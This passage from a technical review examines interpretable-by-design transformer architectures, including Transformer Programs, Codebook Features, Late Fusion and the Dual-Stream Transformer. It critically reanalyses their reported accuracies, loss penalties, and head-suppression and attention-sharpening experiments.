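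The counting heads exist partly to fill this gap. Without them, accuracy dropped to 83.20% on histogram, 55.89% on double histogram and 64.13% on Most-Freq, while accuracy on the four tasks that depend less on counting stayed above 99%. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out counting to eight with copying heads, but they evidently do it poorly.

Each query can also attend to only one key, which makes "attend to every smaller number" hard to express, although hand-written sorting programs rely on that comparison. Friedman and colleagues kept this rule after preliminary experiments in which allowing several keys per query gave similar accuracy but code that was harder to understand.

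Most of the observed failures, however, seem to come from training. Reversing a sequence needs only two layers with one head each, and the paper gives a program that works at any length. Yet with 16 symbols and up to 16 tokens, a model of that size trained from random starting values reached only 23% to 24%. The researchers then set parts of the known solution by hand and let training find the rest:

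| Part left for training to find | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the feed-forward table and final classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| The same, plus which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| The same as the second row, plus which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

In the last row, training could not find the right inputs for a single head even though both heads' matching rules were correct. Adding capacity doesn't solve this problem, because the model is already large enough to represent the solution.

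In a middle case, a solution exists but is impractically large. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, wrote correct programs by hand for several tasks. Their two-layer program for Most-Freq needs a lookup table of roughly N^V entries for inputs of length N and a vocabulary of size V, or about 260,000 for length 8 and six symbols. Their addition program needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers. They do not claim that these programs are the smallest possible.

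### What accuracy per token concealed

Lee and colleagues also re-examined the learned programs. They trained 2,160 models on the original seven tasks and two versions of addition, one of which adds letters as hints about the position of each digit. The original study had counted correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted complete answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The table gives the best models they selected for six of the tasks, before and after they changed the training:

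| Task | Correct tokens | Complete answers | Complete answers after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100.00% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |
| Most-Freq | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |

An addition program that gets three quarters of its digits right almost never gets the sum right.

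Turning the softened model into code can lose much of what it has learned. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right. The program extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16% right, under a slightly different scoring rule based only on the answer's digits. A head that reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another passes on a blend that later components learn to use, but extraction keeps only the first variable. With further training as the temperature fell, the model adapted only partly and finished at 56.12%.

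The loss also varies widely with the random starting point. Five double-histogram models all scored above 99.89% in softened form, but after extraction they scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. Because a good softened model does not guarantee a good program, anyone reporting the tax of such a design should measure it after extraction.

### What exact code buys

The same study offers the best evidence of how useful this readability is. One program for the histogram task, which labels each symbol with the number of times it occurs, answered every sampled test example correctly. A solver that searches for counterexamples then found an input where the program failed, a sequence of seven copies of the symbol 4. The correct answer was seven at every position, but the program gave six.

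The code showed that the relevant rule did count seven 4s, but the classifier's list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts and retrained the whole model from five random starting points. The five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

That is a stronger guarantee than a test score, but it is only partly due to readability, because a small ordinary transformer can also be run on 335,922 inputs. The missing label also explained only some of the failures. A second original model of the same size got 42 inputs wrong, and the correct answer for 36 of them was six, which was on its list. The code did provide a definite reason for one error, which pointed to a change in the data.

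For Most-Freq, reading the code can explain individual mistakes, but it doesn't make the whole program understandable. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. It had counted the 4s correctly, and before that count was added to the second-place scores, 3 led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80. The classifier's weights on the count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4 again. After retraining, a new program returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input. Each program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of code, and the researchers did not recover the full ranking method of either.

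The large gains in the last column of the table did not come from better data alone. The final addition models also had more heads and more training examples. The new Most-Freq model was larger, and its score is for the softened version on a test set with more ties. The idea of adding ties came from a study of wrong answers, done before anyone had analysed the code. Sorting was hard to fix, and about 30 exploratory runs produced only one model without errors.

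Formally checking programs also takes much longer as inputs grow. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of total length seven and had not finished after eight hours at length eight, so the researchers ran all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every input of just three tokens would take 125 trillion runs.

### Two later designs

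*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes both the training and the attention heads. Training moves gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to a related function that can give unlikely options exactly zero weight. The heads blend the matching rule with a continuous score, depending on how uncertain the match is, and the counting heads also receive position information.

They report that accuracy on Most-Freq rose from 76.44% with the original design to 80.80%, while the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On one text classification task, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The largest gain, from 66.78% to 91.81% on double histogram, is less convincing because the original paper had reported 98.40% for that task. Reversing sequences with 16 symbols and up to 16 tokens remained hard, with an accuracy of 59.35%. When Lee and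 colleagues implemented these changes themselves, average token accuracy on Most-Freq fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, so the improvements may depend on details of the set-up.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which keeps the separate variables but makes each one a single number instead of a one-hot vector. The representation therefore doesn't grow with the number of values a variable can take, and variables can hold fractions. Attention heads learn to copy a number from one position, and small feed-forward units combine two numbers at a time. After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a recognisable pattern, such as "copy the previous number" or "copy the largest recent number". They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe each feed-forward unit.

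For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the method recovered the formula

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

which is exactly right for zeros and ones. Extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, against 21 for an earlier method based on recurrent networks. They also achieved low errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, which the earlier method cannot handle. The failures ranged from 0.99 accuracy on adding binary numbers to 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion.

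These results exclude tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, and the extracted formulas are fitted to the network's behaviour, whereas Friedman and colleagues translate the discrete network directly. The design does give some control over what kind of algorithm the model learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units from a model that had computed the larger of two numbers arithmetically, it learned to find the larger one with attention instead. They acknowledge that the design makes models less expressive, and that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

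### Discrete codes inside a language model

All these designs learned small tasks. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) applied a looser form of discretization to language models with up to 410 million parameters. Its method starts from a trained language model, as does sparse post-training, which removes attention links.

Codebook Features gives each attention head a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes. The model replaces the head's output with the sum of the *k* codes that point in the most similar directions. With eight codes, a head can transmit at most 91 bits per token, compared with 1,024 bits for its original output of 64 numbers at 16-bit precision. Codebooks can also follow the feed-forward layers. Tamkin and colleagues then train the whole network further so that it can work with the codes. When they trained only the codebooks,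 the model predicted 31% of next tokens correctly instead of 46%.

The validation losses on Wikipedia articles show the cost, in nats:

| Model | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | |
| 410M, attention, 64 codes per head | 2.55 | 0.14 |
| 410M, feed-forward, 16 codebooks per layer with 64 codes each | 2.57 | 0.16 |
| 410M, attention, 8 codes per head | 2.74 | 0.33 |
| 410M, feed-forward, 100 codes per layer | 3.03 | 0.62 |
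| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 0.31 |

With eight codes per head, the version that the researchers chose to interpret, perplexity rises from about 11 to 15.5. The model then predicts slightly worse than an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which is less than half its size. It also runs at about half its original speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. Each model in the table has codebooks in only one kind of layer, so discretizing both kinds could reduce performance further.

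The codes make the model easier to steer. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active throughout passages on a particular topic and switched them on while the model generated text. The share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the share mentioning video games rose from 2.5% to 75%. This shows that the codes influence the output rather than just correlating with the topic.

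However, they do not make the attention map readable, because the attention weights are still soft and the residual stream still mixes information from many words. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the network stores information at nearby positions and retrieves it later through attention. So a reader who knew which code a head had passed on could still attribute it to the wrong word.

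## The Late Fusion Architecture, whose token stream never changes

Codebook Features left the mixing of words in place, and the Late Fusion Architecture is designed to address it. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream in two and keep one part equal to the original token embeddings in every layer. Attention can fetch content only from that part, so a head in any layer that attends to a word receives only that word's embedding. A Backpack also predicts from fixed word vectors, but it uses them only in its last step.

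### How the two streams work

At each position, the model keeps a token stream *t* and a context stream *c*. The token stream starts as the token's embedding and the context stream as zero. In layer *l*, only the context stream changes:

tˡ = t⁰

cˡ = cˡ⁻¹ + Attention(Q, K, t⁰) + FFN(t + c)

FFN is the feed-forward layer. The model computes queries and keys from the sum of the two streams, so context can affect where a head attends, but the values are the token stream itself. The feed-forward layers also take the sum as input. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together, normalises the result and converts it into scores for the next token. "Late fusion" refers to this final addition, although the model also uses the sum of the streams in earlier layers. The token stream is frozen only in that no layer writes to it, and training still adjusts the embeddings.

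The published equations also leave out the value and output matrices. The models have six heads and embeddings of 384 numbers, so each head handles a block of 64. The first head averages the first 64 numbers of the embeddings it attends to and adds the result to the first 64 numbers of the context stream. The second head does the same with the next 64, and so on.

In the worked example at the start, most of what the head collected came from word C, which had no attention weight. In Late Fusion, the head would collect 0.7 of A's embedding, 0.3 of B's and nothing from C, even if the context stream at position A were full of information from C.

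The design thus meets the first two conditions for a readable map. The content that heads fetch from a position belongs to the token there, and its size and direction are those of a known embedding. The design fails the third condition, that one can compute the effect on the output, because the content then passes through feed-forward layers, which are as hard to read here as in any other transformer.

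### What heads can no longer move

The companion paper *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) says that with a frozen token stream, "attention patterns directly reveal which source tokens influence each position". This is true of the content that heads move, but words can also influence where heads attend, and the attention map doesn't show that influence.

Induction, for example, should still work with a frozen token stream, because it needs context in the key but not in the value. With "Mr Dursley", an early-layer head adds the embedding of "Mr" to the context stream at "Dursley", where the induction head's key can use it. The induction head then fetches the embedding of "Dursley", which the model needs to predict the word again.

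Without an output matrix, the copy of "Mr" occupies the same coordinates as part of the embedding of "Dursley", so the model must learn keys that distinguish the two. Kerce and Fox did not test whether their models form induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways one head can build on another, through its queries, its keys or its values. A frozen token stream rules out only the third. In an ordinary transformer, two heads can combine through values to form what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual head. For example, an early head might copy the subject of each clause to the end of that clause, and a later head might attend to the end of the previous clause. Together they fetch the subject of the previous clause, which neither could do alone.

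They also measured how much virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. They held the attention weights fixed, removed only the contributions that had passed through two heads in a row, and found that the loss changed little. But they suspected virtual heads would matter more in larger models, which can have far more of them. Six layers of six heads allow 540 pairs of heads in different layers, while the 12 layers of 12 heads in the smallest GPT-2 allow 9,504.

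Freezing the token stream also stops heads from moving anything that a feed-forward layer has computed. A running sum shows the problem:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, in the token stream | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Running total, in the context stream | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

In an ordinary transformer, once position 3 has computed the total of 8, position 4 can retrieve that 8 in the next layer and add its own 1. In Late Fusion, position 4 receives only the embedding of "4" from position 3, even if all its attention is on that position, because the 8 is in the context stream and no head can retrieve anything from there.

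Position 4 can instead recompute the total from the original digits. If one coordinate of each embedding holds the digit's value, a head that attends equally to all four positions receives their average, 2.25. Given the number of digits, a feed-forward layer can turn this into 9. This works because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum. If the total resets to 0 whenever it reaches 5 or more, however, order matters. The digits 3, 1, 4, 1 then give totals of 3, 4, 0 and 1, while the same digits in the order 4, 1, 1, 3 give 4, 0, 1 and 4. Because the average no longer determines the answer, position 4 has to collect the digits separately and redo every earlier step itself, and so does every position after it.

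The other way around the limit is to signal through keys. A head at position 4 can attend to position 3 if the key there indicates a total of 8, and to a start marker otherwise. The embedding that arrives at position 4 then shows whether the total was 8. Four such yes-or-no signals can encode any total from 0 to 9, so passing on a single digit would take four of a layer's six heads. A head that divides its attention between the two positions could send a graded signal, but that is one number, whereas an ordinary head moves 64 at once.

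This kind of signalling would also make the attention map misleading again. The map would show a head attending to the "4" at position 3, when what mattered was a total that every earlier digit had contributed to. Chen and Kim found something similar in a Backpack, where the weight on "the" conveyed whether the subject was plural. It is not known whether trained Late Fusion models do this.

A model that writes its running total into the text avoids the problem, because each total is then a token with its own embedding.

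### Four small models and their losses

Kerce and Fox trained four models on two million samples from TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories in a small child's vocabulary, passing over the samples twice. Each model has six layers with six heads each. One is a standard transformer, and the other three have a frozen token stream. Late Fusion also keeps the heads' content separate in its attention layers, and the Channel-Factored Model (CFM) keeps it separate in both its attention and feed-forward layers.

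| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Increase in nats | Increase in % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2M | 1.8114 | | | 6.12 |
| Frozen stream, dense attention | 21.2M | 1.8399 | 0.029 | 1.6% | 6.30 |
| Late Fusion | 18.5M | 1.9063 | 0.095 | 5.2% | 6.73 |
| CFM | 13.4M | 2.1019 | 0.291 | 16.0% | 8.18 |

Late Fusion's loss is 5.2% higher than the standard transformer's, which corresponds to 10% higher perplexity. Part of this increase is unrelated to readability, because Late Fusion also has 17% fewer parameters than the standard transformer (CFM has 40% fewer). A standard transformer with 18.5 million parameters would probably also have a higher loss than one with 22.2 million.

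Kerce and Fox attribute the first 1.6% to freezing the stream and the rest of Late Fusion's increase to separating the heads. The parameter counts give some reason to doubt this. By their description, none of the three frozen models has value or output matrices, so the dense version and Late Fusion could differ only in their queries and keys. A full set of query and key matrices for six layers contains about 1.8 million parameters, but the two models differ by 2.7 million. The dense version therefore seems to have kept some value or output matrices, in which case the 1.6% increase comes from a less restricted design than the one in the equations.

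The companion paper has a second estimate, from models trained for one pass over school teaching materials. The loss was 2.58 with a single ordinary stream, 2.67 with two streams when attention could write to the token stream, and 2.66 with two streams when the token stream was frozen. Splitting the stream therefore raised the loss by about 0.08 nats, and freezing the token stream did not raise it further.

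### Larger models whose values contain no context

Children's stories rarely require long calculations, so they only mildly test a restriction on moving computed results. Two studies that were not about interpretability have tested a similar restriction on larger models and more varied text.

*Value Residual Learning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which every layer reuses the first layer's value vectors, to reduce the memory needed while generating text. A first-layer value vector depends only on the token at its position, so these models can't move computed results as values either. With 82 million parameters and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the loss was 2.774, compared with 2.739 for an ordinary transformer. Across sizes up to 468 million parameters, the design needed about 12.2% more parameters to reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer.

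With sequences of 64,000 tokens, the shared-value model did slightly better, at 2.749 against 2.753. This may only mean that training stopped too early. Zhou and colleagues found that shared-value models learned faster at first but that ordinary ones gradually overtook them, and did so later when sequences were longer.

In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 780M-parameter models, each with the same amount of computation. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is again better, and ran 21 benchmarks, including SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage.

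| Source of the values | Loss | Benchmark average | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with context | 0.722 | 0.260 | 0.396 |
| First-layer values in every layer | 0.741 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Learned vector for each token, last third of layers only | 0.714 | 0.272 | 0.416 |

When no layer's values contained context, the loss rose by less than 3%, but the SQuAD score fell by 42%. Perhaps answering questions about a passage requires moving facts inferred in earlier layers, such as whom a "he" refers to, though He and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The loss evidently understates how much worse such a model performs on some tasks. Late Fusion is stricter, since the models He and colleagues tested kept their output matrices, and nobody has published comparable benchmark results for it.

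Using values without context in the last third of layers improved the model. The 780M model also did better than an ordinary one on 16 of the 21 benchmarks after longer training on 100 billion tokens. In a smaller model that could use both kinds of value in its last layers, training gave the contextual ones little weight. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an eight-layer model, where using first-layer values in only the last three layers lowered the loss from 2.739 to 2.696.

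A partly frozen model might therefore have no interpretability tax. In its late layers, an attention weight on a position would apply to a known vector for the word there. But two thirds of its attention layers would still mix information as before, and their output at the current position goes directly into the prediction.

### Position and coreference tests

Kerce and Fox argue that a frozen stream also leads to a clearer division of labour among heads. They tested this with pairs of short texts, such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same text with the nouns swapped. They count "key" as the right antecedent for "it" in both because a key is more likely to be used, though a box can be used too.

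The position-dependence score is the absolute difference between a head's average attention to the correct noun when that noun comes last and when it comes first. A head that always attends to the most recent noun gets a high score, while one that finds the correct noun in either order scores close to zero.

In the final layer, the highest score was 0.276 for Late Fusion, 0.058 for the standard transformer and 0.032 for CFM. Late Fusion had seven heads with scores above 0.075, five of them in the last two layers. The standard transformer had three such heads and CFM had five. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that information about position stays separate in Late Fusion but not in the standard transformer.

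That doesn't follow, because the score describes how a head behaves, and an ordinary transformer could also learn a late head that attends to the nearest noun. A frozen stream stays separate by construction, whatever the heads do with it. A low score in the last layer could even be a good sign, if it means the heads there respond to meaning. On average, Late Fusion's heads depended more on word order than the standard transformer's (0.061 against 0.032).

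Late Fusion did better on a related measure, the share of heads that prefer the same noun in both orders. It averaged 42%, compared with 19% for the standard transformer and 11% for CFM, but these averages come from only three sentence pairs. Late Fusion's best result was six heads out of 12, so the calculation evidently left out most of the model's 36 heads.

The coreference test measures how often a head gives its largest weight to the word that a pronoun or description refers to, across 29 cases in 13 short prompts. Late Fusion's best head did so 48.3% of the time, and the standard transformer's best head did so 46.9%. These percentages are consistent with 145 scored cases (five times 29), in which case the difference would be two cases.

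Kerce and Fox put more emphasis on another comparison, between Late Fusion's five best heads, which were right 37% to 48% of the time, and the heads with the same layer and number in the standard transformer, which were right 5% to 13% of the time. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there was no reason to expect head 3 in layer 4 of one model to do the same job as head 3 in layer 4 of the other.

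Late Fusion had 12 heads that were right more than 30% of the time, compared with seven in the standard transformer. Its best heads were concentrated in two neighbouring layers, which would make them somewhat easier to find.

Even this result is uncertain, because it is unclear which model it comes from. In the companion paper, Kerce and Fox report the same 48.3% for the same head, but they describe the training text as school materials and put the ordinary model's heads at 25% to 30%. Two separately trained models are unlikely to produce exactly the same figure.

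The role of freezing is also unclear. Kerce and Fox write that a frozen stream without separated heads produced no specialisation, but they give no test results for that model.

### Suppressing the position heads

The most ambitious test is an intervention. Kerce and Fox set the output of each model's position-dependent heads to zero and checked whether the model could still tell a suitable noun from an unsuitable one. If position and meaning were handled separately, removing the first should leave the second intact. They measured this with a semantic preference score, which is the average attention to the tool (such as the key) minus the average attention to the container (such as the box), over 58 prompts. They then expressed the change as an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

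d = (mean after − mean before) / pooled standard deviation

| Model | Heads suppressed | Effect size | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 7 | −0.158 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | −0.298 | | |
| CFM | 5 | −0.672 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 |

The abstract compares Late Fusion's −0.158 with −0.672 for "baselines", but −0.672 is the result for CFM, the researchers' own over-constrained variant, which also has a frozen stream. The standard transformer's result is −0.298, which is less than twice Late Fusion's in magnitude, while CFM's is more than four times Late Fusion's.

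The raw scores are even less favourable. Before the intervention, Late Fusion gave the tool only about half a percentage point more attention than the container. The intervention removed 86% of that small preference, compared with 66% in CFM. Kerce and Fox describe the damage as minimal and attribute the drop to the loss of position tracking, but by this measure the intervention also impaired the model's handling of meaning.

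The effect size looks small partly because Late Fusion's scores varied more from prompt to prompt than CFM's. Calculated from the published figures, the standard deviations were about 0.032 for Late Fusion and 0.020 for CFM. The same drop would have given an effect size of −0.25 if Late Fusion's standard deviation had matched CFM's.

The location of the heads also matters, because suppressing a head's output can change attention weights only in later layers. Most of the heads suppressed in Late Fusion were in the last two layers, so they had one later layer or none to affect. The heads suppressed in CFM were in the third of six layers, so they had three. Late Fusion would therefore tend to show less damage on this test even if its heads were just as entangled.

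Kerce and Fox also suppressed only the most position-dependent head in each model. Late Fusion's preference rose by about 0.002, while the standard transformer's fell by about 0.008. This test avoids the problem of unequal numbers of heads and is better evidence for their claim, but the models still differ in depth.

A more basic problem is that the outcome is itself a set of attention weights. Jain and Wallace originally objected that attention weights can change a great deal without changing the prediction, and Kerce and Fox do not report whether suppressing the heads changed the loss or the predicted words. Late Fusion would make a more direct test easy because a head fetches only known embeddings. One could subtract the part that came from a single word and check whether the scores for the next word change as expected from the map.

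## The Dual-Stream Transformer, which limits how attention heads mix

Late Fusion is one setting of a more general design, which Kerce and Fox describe in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. The general design also has a token stream and a context stream, but its builders can choose whether attention may change the token stream and how freely the heads may exchange content. Kerce and Fox say their recommended setting raises validation loss by 2.5%. That figure excludes the increase from having two streams at all, which is about another 3%.

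### Separate streams for attention and feed-forward layers

In the default setting, attention writes only to the token stream *t*, and the feed-forward layers write only to the context stream *c*:

tˡ = tˡ⁻¹ + Attention(Q, K, V)

cˡ = cˡ⁻¹ + FFN(tˡ + cˡ⁻¹)

Queries, keys and values come from the same sources as in Late Fusion. In the frozen setting, which Late Fusion uses, attention writes to the context stream instead.

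The default setting allows words to mix again, since later heads read what earlier heads have written into the token stream. However, feed-forward output never enters this stream, so its content is always a sum of word embeddings that attention has moved and linearly transformed. A reader could therefore follow every route through the attention layers and compute each word's share exactly, as long as they held fixed the factors that rescale vectors between layers. The shares would not explain the context stream, which also contributes to the prediction.

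### Four ways to combine heads

As in Late Fusion, each head has its own block of the vector, which contains 64 numbers at a width of 512 with eight heads. Before the heads average anything, the value projection can mix the blocks, and the output projection can mix them again afterwards. Each projection uses one of four kinds of mixing:

| Mixing | What block *k* of the output contains | Formula | Parameters per projection |
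|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Block *k* of the input, unchanged | yₖ = xₖ | 0 |
| Independent | Any linear transformation of block *k* | yₖ = xₖWₖ | 8 × 64² = 32,768 |
| Kronecker | A weighted sum of all the blocks | yₖ = Σₕ wₖₕxₕ | 8² = 64 |
| Dense | Any linear combination of all 512 numbers | y = xW | 512² = 262,144 |

Ordinary transformers use dense mixing. Kronecker mixing, which Kerce and Fox recommend, has a single weight for each pair of heads, so a reader can see all the mixing between heads in one projection as an 8 × 8 table. The table shows how strongly one head draws on another's block, but not what the block represents.

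Kronecker mixing cannot do everything that independent mixing can, contrary to the hierarchy Kerce and Fox present, in which each of the four kinds can approximate everything that the ones before it can do. With two heads of two numbers each and the input (1, 2 | 3, 4), independent mixing can swap the numbers in the first block to give (2, 1 | 3, 4), but it cannot bring anything across from the second block. Kronecker mixing can add half of the second block to the first, which gives (2.5, 4 | 3, 4), but it has no general way to swap numbers within a block. The only operations available to both are those that rescale whole blocks. Kronecker mixing has 64 adjustable numbers and independent mixing has 32,768, so Kronecker mixing could hardly reproduce everything that independent mixing can do.

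Other parts of the network may compensate for either restriction, so only training can show which one hurts performance more. Kerce and Fox therefore rank the two by measured loss.

Limiting the mixing of heads also does little to show which words mattered, because when the token stream is frozen, even a dense value projection gives a head only a fixed transformation of the embedding at each position. Restricted mixing might show which head does what. But the heads are not fully separated in the recommended setting, because the dense feed-forward layers combine content from all of them, and later queries and keys are computed from the result.

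### What restricted mixing costs

For the main comparison, Kerce and Fox trained models with six layers, six heads and a width of 516 on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. The models had a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens and trained on two million samples for three epochs.

| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Validation loss | Increase in nats | Increase in % | Perplexity |
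|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | | | 11.2 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 11.9 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 0.08 | 3.3% | 12.2 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 0.20 | 8% | 13.7 |

Kronecker mixing did slightly better than independent mixing despite having fewer parameters, which suggests that exchange between heads helps more than transformations within them. The gap is only 0.02 nats, and Kerce and Fox report one loss per setting, so it could be due to chance. Chance is less likely because the order was the same and the gaps were similar in another set of models, trained for the sharpening test described below. Their losses were 1.80 with dense mixing, 1.84 with Kronecker and 1.87 with independent.

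Kerce and Fox also conclude that mixing matters more in the feed-forward layers than in attention, because separating the feed-forward layers added another 0.12 nats. But the models differ in size. Going by the published dimensions, independent attention removes about 2.7 million parameters, and independent feed-forward layers remove about 11 million more. A dense model cut to the same size would probably have lost some accuracy too, but Kerce and Fox did not train one.

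### The extra cost of two streams

The dense model in that table is the baseline for the advertised 2.5%. Kerce and Fox describe it as standard transformer behaviour, but it already has two streams. They compared one stream with two in a separate series, which used a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, one pass over the data and Kronecker attention throughout. In that series, splitting the stream raised the loss by 0.09 nats (3.5%) in the default setting and 0.08 nats (3.1%) in the frozen one.

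An ordinary transformer has one stream and dense mixing, and neither series included that combination:

| | Dense mixing | Kronecker mixing |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | Not reported | 2.58 (second series) |
| Two streams, default setting | 2.42 (first series) | 2.48 (first series), 2.67 (second series) |

The full performance penalty of the recommended design is the gap between the bottom-right cell and the empty cell. With the token stream frozen, the two measured steps add up to about 0.14 nats, or a little under 6%.

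This estimate is rough because the two series differ in training length, and a nat per token doesn't mean quite the same thing with different vocabularies, since a larger vocabulary has longer tokens that are harder to predict. The two restrictions may also interact. For example, if Kronecker mixing harms a one-stream model less than a two-stream model, adding the steps overstates the total. Still, the estimate is close to the 5.2% that Kerce and Fox found for Late Fusion on children's stories, where they did train an ordinary transformer for comparison.

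Splitting the stream may have a benefit unrelated to reading attention maps. People sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its internal state, for instance to make it talk about a particular topic. This works less well when the vector also raises the probability of unrelated words. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, examined how predictions respond to such changes at intermediate layers, using models with matched vocabularies and parameter counts. In ordinary single-stream models, the response had an effective rank of only 8 out of 516, so changes in most directions had little effect on the predicted words. Splitting the stream raised the effective rank by up to 22, which could make steering more reliable.

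### Different attention patterns and different jobs

Kerce and Fox also varied the number of heads in a Kronecker model while keeping the total width at 512. Their specialisation score is one minus the cosine similarity between two heads' average attention patterns, averaged over all pairs of heads. It is 0 if all heads attend to the same positions in the same proportions and 1 if no two heads attend to any of the same positions.

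The score rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with 16, while the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that interpretability and performance can improve together. But they did not vary the number of heads in an ordinary transformer, where the score might rise just as much. Adding heads also made each one more focused, with average entropy falling from 3.2 to 2.1. Narrow attention patterns overlap less than broad ones, so part of the rise in the score could reflect sharper attention.

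A distinct attention pattern also does not mean that a head has a distinct function. A later study, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026), tested this by removing heads. It compared two small models, each with a frozen token stream and a learned gate on each head. One was trained normally, while the other also had to predict the next token from the stream after every layer, with a small penalty for mistakes at the earlier layers.

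Kerce picked out two heads that seemed to track named entities and removed them in both models. On eight tests of whether a model would keep a word's capitalisation, the probability of the right answer dropped by 11.4% in the model with extra supervision and by 2.1% in the normally trained one. A chart in the same paper gives the drops as 2.7% and 0.7%. The chart also shows a larger drop of 3.3% in the normally trained model on choosing the right gender for a pronoun, which two other heads were supposed to control.

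The headline result is a 23-fold difference in the average effect of removing the heads, measured on 50 pronoun puzzles that require common sense. But the averages are only 1.15% and 0.05%, and both confidence intervals include zero. The effect's spread across puzzles is more informative, with a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the other.

Kerce interprets the small effects in the normally trained model as compensation by other components, which McGrath and colleagues found in ordinary transformers. The effects could also be small because the model made little use of those heads. Either way, splitting and freezing the streams was not enough to make a head's attention pattern a good guide to the effect of removing that head.

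### The sharpening test

The most unusual experiment in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* asks whether a model's attention is really selecting single tokens or depends on blending several. After training, Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores by a factor α before the softmax:

softmax(α · QKᵀ / √d)

At α = 1, the attention weights are unchanged. At higher values, the position with the highest score takes more of the weight. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at α = 1, but at α = 16 the first gets nearly all the weight. Even when the scores differ by only 0.1, the weights go from 52% and 48% at α = 1 to 83% and 17% at α = 16. Kerce and Fox reasoned that a model that relies on blending tokens should fail at high α, while one that has learned a discrete algorithm should keep working.

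| Mixing in attention | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 16 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 27% |
| Dense, with a gate on each head | 1.88 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.39 | 27% |

None of the models collapsed, and Kerce and Fox conclude that the models had learned discrete algorithms. They describe the higher loss as overconfidence and say the models still chose the relevant tokens. But perplexity rose by 35% in the Kronecker model and 67% in the independent one, which is a lot for a change in confidence alone. They could have tested this explanation by counting how often each model's top prediction was still correct.

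The results provide little support for restricted mixing. Dense mixing performs about as well on the test as Kronecker mixing, and independent mixing, which keeps the heads most separate, does worse than either. Kronecker's advantage over dense mixing is small and partly reflects its higher starting loss. Its absolute loss is lower than the dense model's only at α = 16, by 0.02 nats. Kerce and Fox also report that the area under the Kronecker model's loss curve was 2.6% smaller than the dense model's (97.2 against 99.8). The range is 15 units wide and no Kronecker loss exceeds 2.14, so the Kronecker area must be less than 33 and the reported figure cannot be right. Joining the published points with straight lines gives 30.9 for Kronecker and 30.8 for dense.

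The paper attributes the Kronecker model's resilience to heads correcting one another's bad selections through the table of weights. It did not test this, and dense heads can exchange content even more freely. If this explanation is true, it is awkward for a design meant to isolate heads, because when heads compensate for one another, it is hard to establish their roles by removing them.

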